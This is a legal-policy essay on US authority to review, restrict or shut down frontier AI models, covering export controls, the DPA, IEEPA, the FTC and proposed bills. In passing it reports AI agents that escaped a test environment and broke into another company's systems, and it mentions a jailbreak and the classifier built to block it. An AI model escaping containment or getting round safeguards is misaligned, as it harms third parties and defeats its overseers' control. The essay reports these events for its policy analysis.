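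The export order followed a dispute earlier in 2026, in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but they had little to rebut the charge with because the letter stated no reasons.

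### The partial release and the withdrawal

Anthropic's staff and federal officials met almost daily after the shutdown. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, what would lead him to lift the restriction and who would decide.

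On that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let it provide Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong users, and Lutnick concluded that the safeguards were appropriate for these partners. He did not mention Fable 5, the public version, so it stayed offline for four days while Mythos 5, which was more powerful and had fewer safeguards, was back in use.

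This can make sense if officials were worried about who was using the model, because they could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public. It also meant the Commerce Department was choosing a private company's customers.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

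Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models".

Anthropic published its own version of the commitments the same day. It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its engineers available during the tests. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

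Anthropic therefore ended the dispute by promising the government pre-release review, hours after it had been under a compulsory order. Lutnick's June letters had covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the promise extended to future models. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise in court. Anthropic presumably knows that Commerce could respond to a broken promise by sending another letter.

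### The government's best legal argument

The wording of section 4817(b)(1) supports the government's argument. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress evidently expected the department to send letters to individual companies before finishing a public rule. An AI model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is also a natural candidate for a technology essential to national security.

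But this power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. The U.S. Code requires that process to involve several agencies and include public notice and comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed this process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter had not undergone interagency review and that none was required. He explained that BIS needs formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments for a licence, but not for an is-informed letter. That may be correct for such letters in general, but section 4817 requires agencies to work together earlier, when they decide which technologies the Secretary may control. The government could reply that, as Cremean notes, it had flagged AI as an emerging technology years before. It would then have to show that flagging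 a whole field was enough to identify these two models.

The military intelligence rule avoids that problem. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported offensive skills give BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. Semafor also reported that officials were concerned Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China.

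The difficulty is the letter's breadth, since its restrictions covered everyone from Canadian schoolteachers to Anthropic's own engineers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement regardless of country or use. The government's best answer is that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a false name, so a ban limited to China will not keep him out if Anthropic cannot tell where its users come from. This is a reasonable argument for restricting anonymous users of Fable 5, but it does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5 for well-known companies in allied countries. ECRA's statement of policy allows export controls "only to the extent necessary".

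Both grounds also apply only if the models are items subject to the EAR and Anthropic was exporting them. The government can argue this in two main ways for a model that stays on American servers.

The government could argue that some of a model's answers count as technology under export control law. If a user in Iran asks a model how to build part of a controlled radar system and receives accurate instructions, the harm is the same as if an engineer had provided them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* contends that existing law clearly covers such answers and that the developer is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if the user used a jailbreak to get the answer.

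There is some evidence that the problem is real. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably qualify as controlled technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. They tested against the State Department's weapons rules, which are separate from the EAR but have definitions that work in much the same way.

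Lutnick's letter did not openly use this theory. He restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build or use. Most of Fable 5's answers would not help with such an item anyway. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides dispute.

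The government's other main argument relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival model. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied capabilities this way. The government could argue that if a foreign laboratory can get much of a model's value through its answers, then letting the laboratory question the model is close to handing over the technology.

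The risk of copying is a weaker reason to restrict every user than it seems. A person who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet can't realistically copy the model. The risk comes from mass querying, and officials could demand limits on that without stopping ordinary use.

### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Export law treats a frontier model differently depending on how its developer shares it. An export needs a licence only if a rule or a letter requires one.

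| What the developer does | Is it an export? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the model's weights to a server abroad | Yes | The software itself leaves the country |
| Lets a foreign engineer in California work with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | The engineer gets the technology itself |
| Sends a foreign user instructions for a controlled item | Arguably | The answer may be controlled technology |
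| Answers a foreign user's ordinary question | Disputed, but past BIS practice suggests not | The user gets an answer and never gets the model |
| Answers a US citizen's question in the United States | No | Nobody foreign receives anything |

The regulations treat users abroad and foreign users in the United States under separate provisions. For a user abroad, the EAR requires "an actual shipment or transmission" out of the country (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export*, 2016). When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug, her code travels to a server in the United States and an answer comes back, but the model stays in the United States. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls this "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

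ECRA's definition of an export "includes" certain acts, which suggests that others might count, while the regulation's definition is limited to the acts it lists. BIS might therefore be able to write a broader rule under the present statute. Lutnick instead sent a letter under the existing regulations.

For a foreign user inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic has released technology or source code to her. BIS defined "release" in a June 2016 rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees less than someone who glances at a machine on a factory floor, because she does not see the model's weights, source code or design.

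BIS took a similar position on cloud computing in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026. An agency can change its position, but a change made in a private letter to one company with 90 minutes' notice is hard to defend.

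The Harvard essay also argues from the treatment of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, a conversation with Fable 5 should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

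This comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because the exclusion applies to sharing object code with foreigners inside the United States. A company that sends object code abroad has still exported software. BIS also clarified in the Federal Register (2023) that object code does count when someone passes on access information, such as a password, that leads to a release of software. The government could argue that a Fable 5 login is access information, but the rule seems to cover access that lets a person obtain the software, and a customer who logs in can only use the model.

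Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published software in section 734.7. The Harvard essay considers this plausible because the public could use Fable 5, but the argument seems weaker than the one about release. Anthropic sold access to the model and never let customers copy it or pass it on, and if customers never received the software, it is difficult to say that Anthropic published it. The exception would be even harder to apply to Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

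Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using it to control technology that falls under section 1702(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects "informational materials" such as publications. A developer could argue that a model or its answers are informational materials. Even if a court agreed, Lutnick could rely on the military intelligence rule, because the bar applies only to controls under section 4817.

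The regulations give the government a good claim to authority over model weights, a reasonable claim over some dangerous answers and a weak claim over ordinary use. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but no court had ruled on the question when Lutnick withdrew the letter. A developer that sued would also have to deal with ECRA's exemption from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge agencies.

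### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreign users' remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover such access. If BIS could already license the use of a model over the internet, the House would have had little reason to give it that power.

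The inference is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The vote of one house in 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The longstanding BIS opinions on cloud computing are better evidence because they show how the agency understood the regulations before it had a stake in a dispute over them.

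The bill would resolve the objection that remote use is not an export, but BIS would still need a valid control on the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created one in January 2025 by adding the weights of some advanced closed models to the control list. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Lawyers still disagree about whether the rule has been formally rescinded or is just not being enforced, but in either case Lutnick could not use it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a new entry in a holding category on the list, known as 0Y521, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Developers would then at least know in advance which models were likely to need a licence.

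### What export law could not reach

Even if every argument for the letter succeeded, the power would apply only where a foreign person or foreign destination was involved. A developer that checked passports and residence papers and offered a new model only to US citizens and permanent residents inside the country would make no exports, so BIS would have nothing to license. Americans lost access to Fable 5 under the June order because Anthropic had no such checks ready. A developer that had them could keep serving most of its American customers under a similar order, and the threat of one gives developers a reason to build them.

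An American criminal could then use the model to attack an American hospital without breaching the licence requirement. ECRA's stated purposes include countering threats to critical infrastructure, but it does this by controlling what foreign persons receive and, in a few fields such as chemical weapons and foreign military intelligence, what help Americans give. The order would also not cover a model that accidentally caused harm inside the United States, however severe the harm.

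BIS's power to review models is also uneven before release. A developer that has not yet offered a model to anyone may have made no export, so BIS would have no obvious reason to examine the model. But if foreign staff work directly with the weights, BIS could require a licence for their access and use the application to learn about the model. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry officials. A laboratory staffed entirely by Americans would not need such a licence, so the extent of government review would depend on the engineers' nationality.

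Models with published weights are another gap. The exception for published software is strongest when anyone can download the whole model, and the Biden administration's control on weights excluded such models. An order to one American company also doesn't restrict comparable foreign products. While Fable 5 was offline, users abroad could still use Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could do everything in the Amazon report.

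## Whether defense production and emergency powers could support reviews

Export law gives officials no obvious way to examine a model that Americans build and sell only to Americans, but other federal statutes might. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that the government could not track and license frontier models without a new law, but they thought several existing statutes could provide part of the authority needed. Apart from export controls, the most promising included the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers.

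A useful review power would let officials get information from an unwilling developer, hold back a dangerous model, and review it again after release. None of these statutes clearly authorizes all three for an American company's domestic product.

### The survey power in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the President direct industry toward military needs. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress has since widened the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a model that can attack power grids or hospitals plausibly falls within the act's purposes.

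Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the act. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, although the maximum fine is only $10,000. An executive who wilfully refuses can also go to prison for up to a year.

BIS normally uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to wider use of 3D printing, Newsroom America reported. BIS last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

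The section also mentions inspecting a company's "premises or property". Officials could argue that a model is property and that testing it is an inspection, but this argument is untested. A court might well distinguish looking at a company's assets from running experiments on them for a month. Demanding the results of tests the developer has already done is much safer legally.

### How Executive Order 14110 used it

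President Biden's order of October 2023 took the safer course. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security. Companies had to report their training plans and the security around training, who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

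The order did not name section 705, but its wording closely follows that section. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, also described the program as a survey under the DPA. Commerce had begun requiring the reports by 29 January 2024.

Until Commerce wrote a better technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Analysts generally thought the largest models of October 2023 fell below this threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

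Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including any with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Running at full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs use perhaps 40 per cent of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so about a month is more realistic.

These figures determined only who had to report. The order set no standard for restricting models, so a developer whose model tested badly could still release it after reporting the results to Commerce.

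In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have told BIS about any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting program ended.

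The revocation did not change section 705. President Trump or a successor could order similar reports at any time, and BIS could build on the 2024 proposal. The Super Intelligence Force's call for prompt incident reports has no legal basis now, and such a reporting requirement would also provide one.

### Did the reporting duty stretch the act?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) for AI. They argued, among other things, that the DPA is about producing things while Biden was using it to restrain an industry, and that AI posed no national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious. The first is particularly weak against section 705, because a company can answer the government's questions and still produce whatever it likes. As for the second, section 705 does not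 require a national emergency.

Critics have a better argument from history. Past surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden's order required reports "on an ongoing basis", which Bullock and colleagues call unusual. They also note that President George H.W. Bush objected in 1992 even to ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705, which he thought intruded on people who own and work in American businesses. His remark is not binding, but a company could argue that a permanent reporting system is regulation and that Congress authorized only studies.

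The government would probably win a lawsuit challenging a single survey of frontier developers. An annual survey also looks defensible if BIS can say what has changed since the last one, which would not be hard in AI. A standing duty to report every large training run is more doubtful. Nobody sued over Executive Order 14110 in its first nine months, and no court had ruled on the question when the order was revoked.

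Grabow (2026) raises a broader political objection in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. His main concern is subsidies, but the complaint also applies to AI reports, because each use Congress tolerates makes it easier for the next President to add another.

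### Is the act in force in December 2026?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is almost certainly still in force, but perhaps not for long. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) listed 30 September 2026 as the next expiration date. A draft of the autumn stopgap funding law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move that date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

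The President invoked the DPA on 22 October to support oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), which suggests that the signed law kept the extension. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

If Congress misses the December deadline, it will be unclear whether the survey power still applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. Yet section 705 lets the President obtain information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Officials could cite those words to defend finishing a survey during a lapse, but starting a new program for AI would be riskier.

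### Could the DPA stop a release?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act could not support reviews. Title I looks more promising because it lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense.

In theory, officials could use the allocation power to reserve scarce AI chips for developers that pass a review. Bullock and colleagues also consider ordering a developer that fails to meet licensing requirements to prioritize other work. Either would in effect be a licensing requirement. They call such a use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and think it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used their power over orders to get more masks and ventilators made. The objection that the DPA is about production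 is much stronger here than it was against the reports Biden required.

Title III of the Defense Production Act is less coercive. It lets the President subsidize industry with grants, purchases and loans, and officials could make testing a condition of the money. But a frontier developer that can raise billions of dollars privately could decline the money.

Section 708 of the act, which covers voluntary agreements, may be the most practical provision for delaying releases. Companies that jointly agree to hold back products risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives them a defense for actions they take under an agreement the President has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to pause or pace the growth of their training runs.

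President Trump used section 708 in June 2026 to bring arms makers together over munitions shortages, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. He could do the same for the companies that signed the White House accord. Section 708 is one of the four provisions that do not expire, so the December deadline would not affect it. But it cannot make a company join, and the developer that worries officials most may stay out.

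### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the basis for most American economic sanctions. Unlike section 705 of the DPA, it lets officials stop a transaction outright. It also lets them demand records and sworn information about the transactions it covers.

To use IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The statute does not define either adjective, and courts have rarely questioned a President's judgment that a threat qualifies. The President must renew an emergency each year, and some have lasted for decades. Congress can end one by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

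IEEPA's requirement of a foreign connection is a much firmer limit. The threat must have its source wholly or in substantial part outside the United States, and the statute's main power covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest.

President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, so the President could probably block a Russian company from buying access to a new model that helps people break into computer networks. To block a sale to an Ohio hospital, he would have to find some foreign interest in the transaction. Officials read "interest" very broadly and might point to the developer's foreign investors. That would let them reach almost any large American company, so a court would have good reason to be sceptical.

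A model that causes harm on its own is an even harder case. When an American company's agents escape a test in California and break into another American company's systems, the source of the threat is in California.

IEEPA is more useful for gathering information about foreigners who use American technology. In January 2024 BIS proposed to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. Because the proposal stayed close to IEEPA's foreign focus, it would not have given officials information about models that American developers trained for themselves.

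### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment may limit the President's power under IEEPA even when the buyer is foreign. Congress passed the amendment in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include films, photographs and news wire feeds.

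In 2020 President Trump tried to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because the videos that users exchange were probably informational materials, which the amendment exempts. Congress passed a separate statute on TikTok in 2024.

If a developer claimed the same protection for a chatbot's answers, the government could reasonably cite the Treasury's sanctions rules, which deny the exemption to material that is not "fully created and in existence" when the parties make the deal. A model writes its answers on request. The rules also deny the exemption to software that falls under the export regulations, and those regulations may cover a model's weights. No court has settled how these rules apply to AI, and a judge might find the Treasury's reading too narrow for a statute that Congress widened to protect the flow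 of information.

### What *Learning Resources v. Trump* changed

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, concluded that this power does not include the power to tax them.

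The ruling does not directly prevent the President from using IEEPA against an AI model. The statute expressly lets him "prevent or prohibit" covered transactions, and those words fit stopping a sale to a foreign company far better than they fit a tariff. The ruling matters more for broader claims, such as that IEEPA lets the President license every frontier model. That would mean reading a large domestic power into general words about foreign property, and the Court has just rejected a similar reading.

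The same reasoning could count against an expansive use of the DPA, although the two statutes are worded differently and the Court did not interpret the DPA.

### Executive Order 13873 and imported technology

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 to protect the supply chains for information and communications technology. The order relies on IEEPA, so it is subject to IEEPA's limits. It lets the Commerce Secretary block transactions that pose an undue or unacceptable risk, but only if they involve technology from a "foreign adversary" or from a company under its ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

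The order therefore suits reviews of imported models. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic compared with Claude Fable 5, comes from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Commerce could investigate an American bank's use of it, demand documents from the parties and prohibit the arrangement. Fable 5 comes from a San Francisco company that no foreign adversary owns or controls, so an attempt to use the order against it would probably fail before anyone considered its risks.

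In 2024, Commerce prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, after a short transition, from updating copies that Americans already had. The software had been on the market for years, so the order can support action against a foreign product after release. Commerce can also open a new investigation when a product changes.

Commerce could forbid American cloud companies to offer a Chinese open model, but it could not recall downloaded copies. Someone would also surely argue that published weights are informational materials under the Berman Amendment. Even so, Commerce's authority is probably the best existing power for dealing with the Chinese open models that the administration's voluntary framework leaves out.

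### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an emergency or a foreign buyer. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and it applies to AI developers much as it does to sellers of consumer products.

Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to file special reports, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The commission used this power in 2024 to study the partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. A logical next study would cover how developers test their models before release. The commission could repeat that study and publish the general findings without the companies' trade secrets.

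The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, and is using them in its current probe of the AI industry. The commission confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the work began in the summer. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

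The FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Axios, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, reports that each was more than 50 pages long. The commission asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The same person said that the commission planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

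This is much more than officials can get from an unwilling company under the White House accord. But the request for marketing materials shows that the kind of case the FTC knows how to bring is a deception case. The commission can sue a developer for advertising that its agents cannot leave a sealed test environment when its own records show that they have. It could not sue for deception if the developer admitted that its agents sometimes escape, even if those agents were very dangerous.

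The FTC could call the second developer's conduct unfair instead. It would have to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A chatbot that drains its users' bank accounts might meet that test. The test fits poorly with the incidents that prompted much of the concern in 2026, since many involved unreleased models that consumers could not buy, and some of the victims were companies or government websites.

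The commission also has no power to approve a product before launch. It can ask a court for an injunction if it has reason to believe a company is violating the law or is about to. But collecting the evidence usually takes months, and a developer could release two new models in that time.

Settlements can go further than the statute alone. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years after the FTC accused it of failing to protect shoppers from false matches. FTC orders on data security commonly last 20 years and require an outside assessment every two years, with civil penalties for violations. Such an order against an AI developer would come close to recurring review, but it would cover only that developer, and only after the FTC had built a credible case against it.

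### The statutes compared

Another emergency power, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the President close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues note that these might include computers and servers, but they think the government is unlikely to use the power. Congress wrote the section with radio in mind, and shutting down a data center would also cut off every other customer whose work runs there.

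| Power | Can it compel information? | Can it delay or stop a deployment? | Can officials use it repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | Yes | No | Yes for separate surveys; permanent reporting is doubtful |
| DPA, Title I | Only with section 705 | Perhaps indirectly, through chips or priority orders | In theory, while the act is in force |
| DPA, section 708 | No | Only if developers agree | Yes, while the agreement lasts |
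| IEEPA | Yes, about covered foreign transactions | Yes, if the threat and the transaction have a foreign element | Yes, if the President renews the emergency each year |
| Executive Order 13873 | Yes, about technology linked to a foreign adversary | Yes for such technology; almost certainly not for an American model | Yes, under the same yearly renewal |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | No | Perhaps, by closing equipment | Only during an emergency |
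| FTC Act, section 6(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Yes, through investigative demands | Only through a court or commission order against an unfair or deceptive practice | Yes, through new cases or a long-term order |

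## The view that Congress must create the power

If no existing statute clearly lets officials hold back a model that an American company builds for Americans, Congress could pass one that does. Supporters disagree about a lot, including how dangerous the models are. But they agree that the law should name the official who can take a product off the market and require that official to meet a stated standard and follow a known procedure, and only a statute can make those rules last.

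An executive order can name officials and set a procedure, but Executive Order 14409 binds no company and the next President could revoke it. Export control law gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick power over Anthropic in June 2026, but it required so little procedure that his letter included no evidence and no end date.

Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the June shutdown found the export control theory strained, argues that Congress should create the power by statute. Anthropic has asked for a "statutory process", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for legislation in an essay that June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also argues for legislation. The companies' support carries some weight because they would be the law's main targets, but they would also benefit, since a statute could protect them from another 90-minute deadline and perhaps from stricter state laws.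 AP reported in December that it was still unclear how much oversight developers would accept.

Sponsors of the bills in Congress make a similar argument from the government's side. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants officials to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to a statement from his office. An official who doubts his authority may wait too long or stretch a law that Congress wrote for something else.

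### Review before release in the American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act comes closest to the licensing that Executive Order 14409 disclaims. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Commerce Department would work with the Pentagon, the NSA and others on rules for what the bill calls "covered foundation models". Before a covered model's first release, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

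The developer would have to wait for the evaluation period to end, which takes 30 days and could be extended by another 30. It could generally deploy only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

That default answers the objection that a slow agency can block a product by doing nothing. It may also lead NSA reviewers who have not finished by the last day to recommend something cautious, because that is safer for them than letting the model be released. The effect would depend largely on what the regulations allow the NSA to recommend and whether a developer could contest it.

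Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. In a speech on 17 November, he also said that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, because a tester who does not know what foreign intelligence services are attempting may not test for it. It is less obvious that the NSA has enough staff to examine every major American model within 60 days.

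### Shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill requires companies to keep the ability to turn their systems off, and lets the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after something has gone wrong. It includes no review before release. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the department would update the bill's definitions through CISA, its cybersecurity agency.

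The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn its users as far as practicable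 and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then inspect its premises to verify compliance.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If he did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

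The bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. A company that lost its appeal could remain under the order indefinitely, even if it had fixed the fault, unless the Secretary chose to lift it. The drafters could easily correct this, but as written the bill gives officials a strong remedy with fairly few procedural safeguards.

The revenue test would also delay coverage of new models if a court read it literally. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025 and the bill would not cover it until January 2027 at the earliest. Homeland Security could avoid this by treating a developer's whole line of models as one technology, or by changing the definition in the annual update the bill requires.

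The bill might not apply to the breach that prompted it. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they were inside another company's systems. It would be harder to answer the objection that the test also used a model OpenAI had not released, since the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

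### Audits and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is the most detailed of the bills. It leaves routine oversight mostly to private auditors and gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue emergency orders. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with two more members from each party on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act.

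The bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is the main threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, but the bill's count includes later fine-tuning. Covered developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it. They must also tell Commerce about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

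Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they did. They must register with Commerce and send it summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, puts roughly five companies in it. Each must retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by Commerce, for continuing assessment. The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own plan, while the licensed body judges whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. The licensed body reports to Commerce and the developer at least every six months, and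 Commerce can demand an extra assessment at any time. Violating the reporting, audit or assessment duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

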